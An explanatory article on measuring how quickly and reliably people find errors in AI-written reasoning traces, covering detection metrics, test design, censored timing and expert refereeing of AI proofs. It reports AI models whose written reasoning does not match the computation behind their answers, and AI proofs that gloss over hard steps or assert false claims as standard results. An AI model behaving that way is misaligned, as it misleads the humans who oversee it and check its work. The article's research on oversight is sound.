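# How Long People Take to Find an Error in AI-Written Reasoning

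## What counts as finding an error in a machine's reasoning

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. A *trace* is the written reasoning, or the record of actions, that an AI system shows with its answer. It consists of *steps*, which are single statements, calculations or actions that somebody could check one at a time. The *reader* is the person who checks them.

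Models write reasoning traces mainly because doing so improves their answers, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), but people can also check the traces for mistakes. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, according to Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. By that standard, a reader who approves traces without catching any errors does not provide effective oversight.

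Ordinary users check traces too, mostly to decide how far to trust an answer. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they inspect traces sometimes or often. The traces Chen and colleagues had in mind run from dozens of steps to more than a hundred. Many readers never see the raw text. In March 2026 the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of the reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed all of it. Someone who reads only the summary may never see an error in the raw text.

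### A five-step example

A bakery bakes 7 trays of 12 rolls, throws away 9 burnt ones, packs the rest in bags of 5 and sells every bag for £3. Ingredients cost £20. What is the profit? Suppose a model produces this trace:

| Step | Trace | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 12 = 84 rolls baked | 84 |
| 2 | 84 − 9 = 65 rolls left | 75 |
| 3 | 65 ÷ 5 = 13 bags | 15 |
| 4 | 13 × £3 = £39 from sales | £45 |
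| 5 | £39 − £20 = £19 profit | £25 |

Only step 2 contains a mistake of its own. Steps 3 to 5 are sound arithmetic on a wrong number.

*Detecting* the error means correctly saying that the trace contains one. *Locating* it means naming step 2. *Explaining* or *repairing* it means seeing that 84 − 9 is 75 and carrying that through to £25. A reader can manage one without the next. For example, someone who ignores the trace, works the sum alone and gets £25 has detected an error without locating it.

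Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured both abilities on problems much like this one in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Undergraduates judged worked solutions of four to seven steps to grade-school word problems. Most of the solutions contained a *planted error*, a mistake inserted on purpose so that its location is known. When the solutions appeared as plain text, readers correctly judged whether there was an error 73.5% of the time and identified the step containing it 66.1% of the time.

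Someone can pick out the faulty step without understanding what is wrong with it. The evidence for this comes from models acting as critics. In one example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a critic correctly identified step 2 as the error in a handshake problem, but then changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The paper therefore counts a critic as successful only if it also supplies a valid correction. A repair can also fail because it starts after the mistake. If a reader blames step 3 of the bakery trace and asks the model to redo the work from there, the model starts from the same 65. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes this failure in a physics problem, where the model restarted at step 9 although the mistake was in step 6, and the new attempt failed too.

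Detecting an error means finding a fault in the reasoning trace, which often has one even when the final answer is right. Comparing the answer with an answer key would miss such errors. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. In mathematics, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found wrong steps in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. The models they tested are now old, but the share rose with difficulty for every one.

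### Why the first wrong step is the target

The number of wrong steps in the bakery trace depends on the rule for counting them. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of proofs and other open-ended mathematics, counts a step as incorrect if it rests on an earlier error, which gives four wrong steps. A rule that checks only whether each step follows from the one before gives one. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) accepts a later step that merely restates the earlier error, but marks a step as wrong if it uses the error to push the reasoning forward. Zheng and colleagues use the case of a solver who writes x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does flawless algebra on it, and they conclude that the correctness of the later steps is hard to settle. Step 2 is the first error under all of these rules, so researchers mostly ask for the first error.

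Labelling effort is another reason. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps of model-written mathematics, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. They argue that without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct takes the same work as finding its first mistake, so asking for the location adds little. Yeadon and colleagues add that it is easier to agree on the first false step than on the most damaging one, because identifying the most damaging step requires a second, less reliable judgement.

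Readers do not always notice an error at the first wrong step. If the wrong answer in step 2 were 66 instead of 65, step 3 would give 13.2 bags. A reader who skimmed the subtraction would stop there and might well blame the division. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat this gap formally by asking whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can build on it. When a step passes the first test but fails the second, the problem has become visible, but its source may be that step, the next one or an earlier one. Checking forwards one step at a time can therefore lead a reader to blame the wrong step.

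Mistakes that the model later corrects are also hard to classify, such as when it writes 65 and changes it to 75 two lines later. The instructions in *OPV* (2025), a project on automatic checking of long traces, count a step as correct if a later revision properly fixes it. Yeadon and colleagues don't count it as an error when a model tries an approach and drops it, but they do count any false claim made along the way. Test designers have to choose one rule and tell readers which one they used.

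Even with a rule, experts disagree far more often about where an error is than about whether there is one. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators labelled 18 physics traces. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step and 64% to within one step. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern among annotators with doctoral-level mathematics who had reference solutions. On the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the sound solutions and 48% of the faulty ones. Those figures exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded, mostly because no three annotators out of five could agree.

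When a difficult piece of reasoning contains a model's own mistakes, the answer key's choice of the wrong step can be debatable, so a reader who picks a different step may only be disagreeing with the key. Planting an error removes that doubt, but Yeadon and colleagues note that a planted error may not resemble the mistakes models really make.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

It is a *hit* when a reader flags a faulty trace and a *miss* when the reader accepts one as sound. The *miss rate* is the share of faulty traces that readers accept. Flagging a sound trace, or a sound step, is a *false alarm*.

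The percentage of correct verdicts combines these into one number. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, each participant saw nine faulty solutions and one sound one. The *error share*, the proportion of traces in a batch that contain an error, was therefore 90%. A participant who marked every solution "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90%, well above the 73.5% achieved by participants who read the solutions in plain text. With only one sound solution per person, the study also provides little evidence about any individual's false alarms.

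Signal-detection theory, which Langer and colleagues apply to human oversight of AI, separates the ability to tell faulty from sound from the general inclination to say "faulty". It pictures a reader who gathers some amount of evidence that a trace is wrong and flags the trace when that amount passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the two standard formulas:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
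- leaning: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve (z of 50% is 0, and z of 80% is about 0.84). A d′ of zero means the reader flags sound traces as often as faulty ones. The reader leans towards answering "sound" when c is positive and "faulty" when it is negative. Both formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for sound and faulty traces.

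Take two readers who each judge 50 faulty and 50 sound traces:

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Sound traces flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 8% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| c | 0 | 0.58 |

Reader B distinguishes faulty reasoning from sound about as well as Reader A, but misses twice as many errors because B wants more evidence before objecting. Urging B to be more suspicious would reduce misses but increase false alarms. It would not raise d′, which requires other changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what can stop an overseer from noticing a cue at all: a badly designed interface, too little time, or lapses in attention, motivation or training.

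The d′ formula doesn't work for perfect scores, because z of 100% is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11. This can change the result considerably in small samples. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the correction lowered the d′ of one model with a perfect hit rate from 5.50 to 3.41.

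The measure d′ also ignores where the reader places the error. A reader who objects to step 1 of the bakery trace, which is correct, still scores a hit because the trace has an error elsewhere. Yeadon and colleagues account for location by sorting verdicts on faulty traces into four outcomes: a flag before the first error, on it, after it, or no flag at all. An early flag is in effect a false alarm, even though the trace is faulty.

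### What the clock measures

*Checking time* runs from opening a trace to giving a verdict, whether or not the reader finds an error. *Time to locate* runs from opening the trace to recognising the wrong step. On the bakery trace, a quick reader might spot the 65 after ten seconds, then spend another half minute reading steps 3 to 5, making sure it is wrong and filling in the form.

Most studies record only checking time. Zhou and colleagues used a system that logged the total time spent on each solution, which averaged 64.7 seconds for plain text, with a standard deviation of 40.9. That total includes typing the number of the faulty step, so it doesn't show how long people took to find the error.

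For staffing, checking time is the more useful figure anyway, since an employer pays for the whole reading, and a sound trace has no error to locate. A missed error has no time to locate either, so an average over successful finds describes only the errors that readers caught. (Time-outs and readers who give up raise a related problem for whoever designs the test.)

### An error in the text and an error in the computation

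The written reasoning discussed so far may not describe the computation that produces the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and its developers cannot read them directly.

Suppose the bakery trace ran as in the table, ending at £19, but the model then gave the correct final answer, £25. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls this silent error correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) produced it deliberately by planting slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of several open models and letting the models continue. When the DeepSeek-R1 models worked on grade-school problems, the error stayed in the reasoning but the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases. Without planted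 slips, a right answer followed wrong reasoning in under 2% of cases. Silent correction therefore happens mostly in tampered traces, at least on easy problems, and a test built from planted errors is likely to include some right final answers.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether 80 English speakers with university degrees could tell from the text which steps a model relied on. The team deleted one sentence from a trace, had the model write a later target sentence again, and counted the target as causally dependent on the deleted sentence if its meaning changed. Each of 50 questions showed four earlier sentences, and the target depended on exactly one of them. Participants picked the correct sentence 29% of the time, against 25% by chance. Nobody scored above 48%, and taking longer over a question did not help. Even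 on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

The result is striking but narrower than it sounds. In the example that Levy and colleagues print, the right choice is the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model would have written a different sentence next. A sensible reader would look for logical support instead of this kind of influence. Scores also varied by model, with participants scoring 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on those from Qwen3-32B.

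Other measures of how much answers depend on the written steps are more encouraging. *GPO* (2025), a paper on training models by their critical steps, asked 50 students to choose the most critical of four steps in each of five problems. Between 44% and 88% chose the step that the paper's method had picked. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested two small models on artificial look-up tasks. They overwrote the internal signals at a stated step with those for a different entry, and in 77% of cases the final answer changed to match. In the weaker model the figure was 55%, and it fell to 30% on the longest tasks. So the answer often does depend on the written steps, but reading them is a poor way to learn which ones matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe two nearly identical sentences of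 self-doubt in one trace. One changed nothing, while the other raised the model's chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read such traces fell well short of the achievable accuracy at identifying the steps that mattered.

None of these experiments on dependence asked anyone to find a mistake. A reader can check whether 84 − 9 equals 65 without knowing what happened inside the model. People do far better than chance at finding mistakes. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, students who read plain text named the faulty step about two times in three, while a random pick among four to seven steps would succeed at most one time in four.

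## Running a timed error-finding test

The students who named the faulty step two times in three had no time limit and were reading solutions to short school problems, and nearly all the solutions contained an error. A team that checks forty-step traces against a deadline can't rely on their score. It can run its own test by giving readers traces with known errors, timing them and counting the errors they find. The team makes most of the decisions before the test starts, and a single sentence in the instructions can change the result severalfold.

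### Choosing the traces

The test traces should match those that readers check at work in model, kind of task, display and approximate length. This is difficult because the controls that make a comparison fair also tend to make the traces less typical. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning and kept only problems that the model solved correctly in all six. Only 27 of 140 candidate problems qualified, presumably the easy ones, and their traces averaged fewer than four steps.

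Readers may also be able to solve the problem themselves, so the test partly measures problem-solving. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, avoided this by giving high-school graduates physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow the reasoning but not enough to work out the answer. That suits a study of how persuasive explanations are, but not a test of expert checkers, who often can solve the problem and should be able to. The study also used a safeguard that works for both types of research. Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they already knew the answer, might solve the problem given time, or could not solve it. Those who claimed to know the answer had to write it down. A tester can then analyse those trials separately.

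Palod and colleagues gave each person eight problems. Four were the same for everyone, and four were drawn at random from a larger pool. The shared problems allow a comparison on identical material, and the random ones make it less likely that the result depends on a few unusual problems.

Showing one reader several versions of the same problem is riskier. In Lim and colleagues' error-finding task, each participant saw a single problem in all six layouts. By the third version, a reader knows the answer and probably which step to check. Random ordering spreads that advantage evenly over the layouts, but the readers will still appear faster and more accurate than people seeing the problem for the first time.

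### Planted or natural errors

A tester who plants an error knows where it is and can put the same error into several displays. Natural errors are ones the AI actually made, but someone has to find them before the test, and experts often disagree about exactly which step is wrong.

Natural errors can also be too easy to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used two collections of faulty code written by ChatGPT, one with natural bugs that an earlier rater had pointed out and the other with bugs that paid contractors had inserted. The natural bugs were typically easier for people to spot because a person had already spotted them. A firm that builds its test from past complaints will have the same problem, since nobody complained about the errors that everybody missed. To avoid it, experts would have to check a random sample of traces thoroughly.

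The contractors were asked to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. A miss rate measured on these bugs probably overestimates the miss rate in everyday work.

Planted errors can also be the wrong kind. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) planted calculation errors that carried forward through later steps.

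*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* then examined 74 faulty chains that GPT-4 had produced unprompted and found an error of that type in 7. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that its planted errors occur naturally, which is fair, but a test built only from such errors would leave out the kinds found in the other nine-tenths of the faulty chains.

Two papers are more reassuring. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers took 100 multiplication traces in which a model had made a calculation error, cut each one just before the error, and generated 10,000 artificial wrong steps for that point. The artificial steps included nearly all of the model's real errors. *Aegis* (2025) compares planted and real failures in records of several AI agents working together. On a measure of difference in meaning,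 the planted failures differed from a collection of real ones by 0.521, while two collections of real failures differed from each other by 0.490. Both results concern how similar artificial and real errors are as text, and neither paper timed people looking for them.

Planted errors are therefore good enough for comparing two displays or two groups of readers on the same material. To measure an absolute miss rate, the test should also include natural errors, with separate results for each kind. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides both kinds in a set of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, which experts either validated or marked with their errors. Repair histories are another source, though they contain only errors that somebody caught. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026), a test of AI agents that diagnose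 faulty data systems, uses public software fixes where the fault appeared before the fix and vanished after it, so the fix shows where the fault was.

Planting an error takes some care because the edit itself can give the error away. If a tester changes 75 to 65 in step 2 of the bakery trace but leaves "75 ÷ 5 = 15" in step 3, readers can find the error by comparing the two lines, without doing the subtraction. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a study of AI judges, one edit cleanly replaced the correct final value with the same wrong number wherever it occurred. A clumsier edit deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the answer back on a new line, which left a visible break.

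A trial run catches most of these faults. Before their code review experiment in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had two security engineers look for the planted flaws and then ran 13 pilot sessions. They kept revising the code until it had no other distracting problems.

### Sound traces and the error share

A test must include traces without errors to measure false alarms. These traces need as much verification as the faulty ones, because wrong reasoning can still lead to a right final answer. Radiologists' tests set a good standard for this verification. *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes a set of 60 mammogram cases, 20 with a cancer confirmed by biopsy and 40 normal ones confirmed by a clear screening two years later.

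The tester also has to decide what share of the traces should be faulty. If half are faulty, a reader who always answers "faulty" scores 50%, rather than the 90% they would score if nine in ten were faulty, and the test yields about as much evidence on false alarms as on misses. Palod and colleagues used equal numbers of faulty and sound traces. Zhou and colleagues used nine faulty solutions and one sound one, and they acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted each reader to see all nine kinds of error, which would have required 18 solutions in a balanced set, and they worried that readers would tire. Readers of plain text took 65 seconds per solution on average, so 18 solutions would have taken them about 20 minutes. Giving each reader five of the nine kinds of error and five sound solutions would have balanced the test while keeping it at ten solutions.

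Using equal numbers of faulty and correct traces also has a drawback, because errors may be much rarer at work and people are less watchful when errors are rare. But a test with a realistic share of errors takes much more reading. If one trace in twenty is faulty, a reader must get through 200 traces to meet ten errors. A sensible compromise is to use a balanced test to compare displays or readers, and a smaller test with the real share of errors to measure how far performance drops.

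The number of faulty traces should vary from reader to reader, because someone who knows that four of eight are wrong can stop reading after flagging four. It also helps to prepare a sound and a faulty version of every trace and give each reader only one version of each, so that differences between problems cancel out.

### Instructions, pay and the time limit

People find more errors when they know to look for them. Braz and colleagues asked developers to review 160 lines of Java with two planted security flaws: an outdated method of scrambling passwords and an error log that exposed passwords. Of the 33 developers told only that the researchers wanted to improve code review, 21% found the first flaw and 3% found the second. Of the 41 also asked to look for security problems, 61% found the first and 46% found the second. Developers in the first group who missed the exposed passwords most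 often said they had been concentrating on something else.

This was code rather than AI reasoning, but the question "Which step is wrong?" on a form gives readers the same kind of hint. A test with that question measures what readers can find when they search. To learn what they find in ordinary work, the tester has to hide the faulty traces among normal tasks, ask for the usual approval or comments, and explain the test afterwards.

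Pay matters because a bored participant can accept everything. Palod and colleagues paid participants $3.00 plus $0.25 for each correct judgement, up to $5.00 in total, so a miss and a false alarm each lost them the same bonus. If missed errors do more damage than false alarms at work, the bonus scheme can penalise misses more heavily, but readers will then raise more false alarms. Bonuses for speed are harder to justify because they reward participants for stopping reading early.

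A time limit keeps the cost down and can match a real deadline. If staff have five minutes per trace, the test should allow five minutes too. Results under a longer limit do not show exactly how readers would perform under a shorter one, because people adjust their pace to the time they have.

### What to record

For each trace, the software should save the verdict, the step named, the reader's confidence, and timestamps for when the reader opened the trace, first clicked on a suspect step, and gave the verdict. The time from opening to first click approximates the time to locate the error, and the time from opening to verdict is the checking time. Questions about confidence or the type of error should come after the clock stops.

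Lim and colleagues let readers choose "No error", a numbered step or "I cannot determine". The last option saves people from guessing, but it needs its own column in the results. The study counted it as flagging an error. For one layout, 26 of 27 faulty traces therefore counted as flagged, although readers had not named a step in three of the 26.

Confidence ratings are easy to collect and let a tester compare different thresholds for an objection without running the test again. The radiologists rated each case from 1 (certainly normal) to 5 (certainly cancer). From such ratings, a tester can calculate how many misses and false alarms would result if only a 5 counted as an objection, or if a 4 or 5 did.

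### When time runs out

Suppose ten readers have 300 seconds to find the error in a trace. Six find it, after 40, 60, 80, 110, 150 and 220 seconds, and four run out of time. The six who find it take 110 seconds on average. This average underestimates how long the error takes to find because it leaves out the four readers who needed more than 300 seconds.

Statisticians call the four unfinished times *censored*: the tester knows only that each is longer than 300 seconds. Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, warn that discarding such trials can make the mean too short. The simplest remedy assumes that a reader who is still searching has the same chance of finding the error in every second. The estimated rate is then the number of finds divided by all the time spent searching:

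- time spent by the finders: 40 + 60 + 80 + 110 + 150 + 220 = 660 seconds
- time spent by the others: 4 × 300 = 1,200 seconds
- rate: 6 finds in 1,860 seconds
- average time to find the error: 1,860 ÷ 6 = 310 seconds

This estimate is nearly three times the finders' average. It is also longer than anyone searched, so it relies heavily on assuming a constant rate. Under that assumption, half the readers should have found the error by about 215 seconds, but half had found it by 150. With ten readers, the gap could be due to chance. It could also mean that some people see the error fairly soon and others would never see it, in which case there is no average time to find it. It is safest to report that half found the error within 150 seconds and 60% within 300. The useful number for a budget is the average time spent per reader, 1,860 ÷ 10 = 186 seconds.

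The same bias arises when researchers keep only successful attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) bases its human task times on 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460, after dropping failures and attempts that were unsuitable for other reasons.

Dropping slow readers also shortens the average. Zhou and colleagues excluded four of 129 participants who averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds per solution, because they might have been guessing or distracted. The rule is reasonable, but each group had only about 31 people, so one slow reader could change the results. Adding someone who averaged 450 seconds to a group that averaged 65 would raise its mean by 12 seconds, more than the gap between the fastest and slowest displays in that study. A tester should set such rules in advance and report the results with and without the excluded readers.

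### When a reader wrongly says "sound"

A reader who runs out of time might have found the error with more time, but one who declares the trace sound has stopped looking and misses it. Statisticians call declaring the trace sound a *competing outcome*, because it rules out finding the error.

In a variant of the example, two of the four unsuccessful readers wrongly say "sound", at 90 and 120 seconds, and the other two run out of time. If the tester treats the wrong verdicts as censored times, the total search time falls to 1,470 seconds and the estimated average falls from 310 to 245 seconds. The error seems quicker to find only because two readers stopped searching early.

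The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method for censored data, also overstates how many readers find the error, because it assumes that those who leave early would have gone on to find it at the same rate as those who stay. Here it estimates that 71% of readers find the error within 300 seconds, when 60% did. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) describes the same mistake in a study of transplant patients, some of whom died before their disease could return. Treating the deaths as censored put the five-year risk of relapse at 51.5%, while the correct analysis gave 31.6%.

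Panis and colleagues recommend analysing right and wrong responses together. The tester divides the time into periods and calculates, for each one, how many of the remaining readers answered and how many of those answers were right:

| Period | Still reading at the start | Found the error | Wrongly said "sound" | Answered in this period | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 s | 10 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 75% |
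| 100–200 s | 6 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 200–300 s | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 100% |

Two readers (20%) were still working when time ran out, and another 20% missed the error. More time might help the unfinished readers, but those who missed the error answered "sound" with at least 180 seconds left, so they need a different remedy.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new display cuts the miss rate from 35% to 20%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference in either direction where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of faulty traces in each group is:

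n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.275 × 0.725) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.80)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 138

Here 0.275 is the average of the two miss rates, 0.15 is the difference between them, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen risks. If half the traces are faulty, each group needs 276 traces, or about five hours of reading at 65 seconds per trace. If one in twenty is faulty, each group needs 2,760 traces, or about 50 hours.

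In each group, 138 trials are enough only if the trials are independent. Trials from the same person are not, because a careful reader catches more errors than average on every trace. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of faulty traces per reader and r is the correlation between results from the same reader. With ten faulty traces per reader and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 262 trials, or 27 readers instead of 14. Having every reader use both displays, on different traces, usually reduces the number needed, because each reader's results on one display can be compared with their results on the other.

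Repeating traces causes a similar problem. If everyone reads the same ten faulty traces, the test covers ten errors, however many readers take part.

Existing studies often fall well short of these numbers. Lim and colleagues had between 23 and 26 sound traces for most layouts, so their lowest false-alarm rate (7.7%) came from 2 of 26 traces and their highest (20.8%) from 5 of 24.

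## Estimating checking time and misses from length

The students in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues took about a minute on each solution of four to seven steps. Planners may want to scale that figure up to traces of forty or four hundred steps, but researchers have rarely set out to time people on longer traces. Most published times come from projects that paid people to label errors, usually to train or test models, and then reported the hours spent.

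Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, had undergraduates mark competition proofs as right or wrong. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators marked errors in the traces of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a search engine or a code editor to carry out tasks. For *Hard2Verify*, experts graded every step of olympiad-level proofs. Two projects on peer review timed people on scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged individual criticisms, some of them AI-written, of papers, and in *FactReview* (2026), graduate students looked for problems in whole papers. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, had 30 mathematicians referee AI-written proofs of research problems.

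| Material | Time per item | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems of 4 to 7 steps, from Zhou and colleagues | 65 seconds | One reader's verdict, including typing the step number |
| A web agent's trace | About 4 minutes | One reader checking one trace |
| Competition proofs, from Yang and colleagues | About 6 minutes | At least two readings, with 48 proofs to each problem |
| Single criticisms of papers, from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 9.5 minutes | Scores for correctness, significance and evidence, with comments |
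| Agent traces, from *TRAIL* | 30 to 40 minutes | The first annotation only; four rounds of verification brought the total to about two hours |
| Whole scientific papers, from *FactReview* | 96 minutes | Opening the paper to submitting a review, without AI help |
| Olympiad-level proofs averaging 9 steps, from *Hard2Verify* | 153 minutes | 90 minutes of grading and 63 of review |
| Research-level proofs of up to 12 pages, from Abouzaid and colleagues | At most 4 to 6 hours | One referee's report; a ceiling worked out from a two-day meeting |

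### Why the table is not a scaling law

A line fitted through these figures would mostly reflect differences between the projects. These differences are clearest in the two sets of mathematics at either end. Zhou's readers spent roughly 12 seconds per step. The proofs in *Hard2Verify* had only a few more steps each (1,860 across 200 responses), but the first grader spent nearly ten minutes per step, about fifty times as long.

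The grading instructions explain much of the gap. Graders had to label every step, including those after the first error. When a step used a known theorem, they had to confirm that the theorem's conditions held and that the model had stated its conclusion correctly. If the model wrote that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to check that it did. They had the official solution and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models, so a reader without those aids might well need longer.

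The project's total of more than 500 hours also covers more than one reading of each proof. Grading a response took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63, though the longest response took up to four hours. Over 200 responses, those averages add up to 510 hours, which fits the published total if the 63 minutes covers all three rounds of review. For one expert reading each proof once, 90 minutes is therefore a better starting estimate than the two and a half hours per proof that comes from dividing the total by 200.

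The figure of six minutes per competition proof is misleading in a different way. It comes from 90 hours of work on 864 proofs, but two undergraduates labelled each proof and a third settled disagreements, so a single reading averaged about three minutes at most. The proofs were 48 attempts at each of 18 problems, so the readers could learn a problem once and reuse that knowledge, which someone who meets a new problem in every trace cannot do.

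Counting steps doesn't reliably predict checking time within a single project either. *TRAIL* drew its traces from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs. In the samples that reviewers double-checked, GAIA traces averaged 21 model or tool calls and SWE-Bench traces averaged 15. Yet annotators took 30 minutes over a typical GAIA trace and 40 over a typical SWE-Bench one, presumably because code takes longer to check than a web search. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, each about one aspect of a paper, which is nearly ten minutes for what amounts to a single step.

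The time needed to check the same text can also vary widely. Reviewers in *FactReview* took 96 minutes per paper when working alone and 25 minutes when they had a report from an AI tool, although the papers were no shorter.

Averages often leave out the slowest cases. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded AI proofs, could decline a proof they found too complex or convoluted. *Hard2Verify* removed responses that consisted of a few long, dense steps. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how length affects misses, but its longest text was 150 words.

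At the other extreme, *SearchAuditor* (2026) covers agents that search the web. Its failed traces averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, the word fragments that models process. At a rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 49,000 words, or four hours of reading at 200 words a minute. The team judged that reading every trace from end to end would be too slow, so a language model first proposed places where an error might be, and annotators checked those against the trace. Data on unaided reading times are therefore scarcest for the longest traces.

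### How long experts take over research-level proofs

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own unpublished research. In the second batch, four systems produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Thirty referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026 to judge the solutions, with two or three referees judging each one.

Those numbers give an upper limit on the time per proof. Thirty people working for two days had 60 working days in total, and two or three reports on each of 39 solutions make 78 to 117 reports. Each report can therefore have taken at most about half to three-quarters of a day on average, or four to six hours, unless the referees also worked evenings. The reading time was probably lower, since the referees also had to assess novelty, exposition and citations and write the report. Each referee also handled about three or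 four solutions to the same problem, which saves time, as it did with the 48 competition proofs.

Two days is fast by the field's standards. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, says refereeing a proof usually takes half a year or more, though the paper presumably spends most of that time waiting. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

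For the third batch, in October 2026, another 30 reviewers spent two days on up to 50 answers from five systems. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for wrong answers in this batch, to encourage systems to submit nothing instead. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this made the effort of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal refereeing, and it shows why a quick verdict shouldn't count as a finished check. Scientific American expected the submissions to take experts days to vet. OpenAI (2026) posted ten attempts on 14 February and at first thought its solution to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and analysis by outside mathematicians. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers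 found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet.

Page count is a particularly poor guide to how long this kind of work takes to check, because AI systems tend to write at length about the wrong parts. Referees in the second batch repeatedly complained that solutions explained the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes just citing "standard arguments". A reader can get through the routine pages quickly and then spend hours on one sentence.

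Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, found that all eight proofs they generated with a mid-range model, on three problems from the first batch, depended on at least one substantial unjustified claim. One proof relied on the false claim that two probability measures were equivalent, which it presented as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The problem was meant to test that very point. The reasoning from there was correct but led to a wrong answer, so checking that each step follows from the one before would not expose the error. A specialist might reject the proof in a minute, while someone outside the field could spend a day on it and accept it.

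Missing explanation can make checking a result slower than finding it. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), researchers used language models to construct a counterexample to a conjecture about a machine-learning algorithm. Reviewing the argument and its computer certificate took longer than producing the solution with the models, mainly because the models' presentation had gaps and ambiguities.

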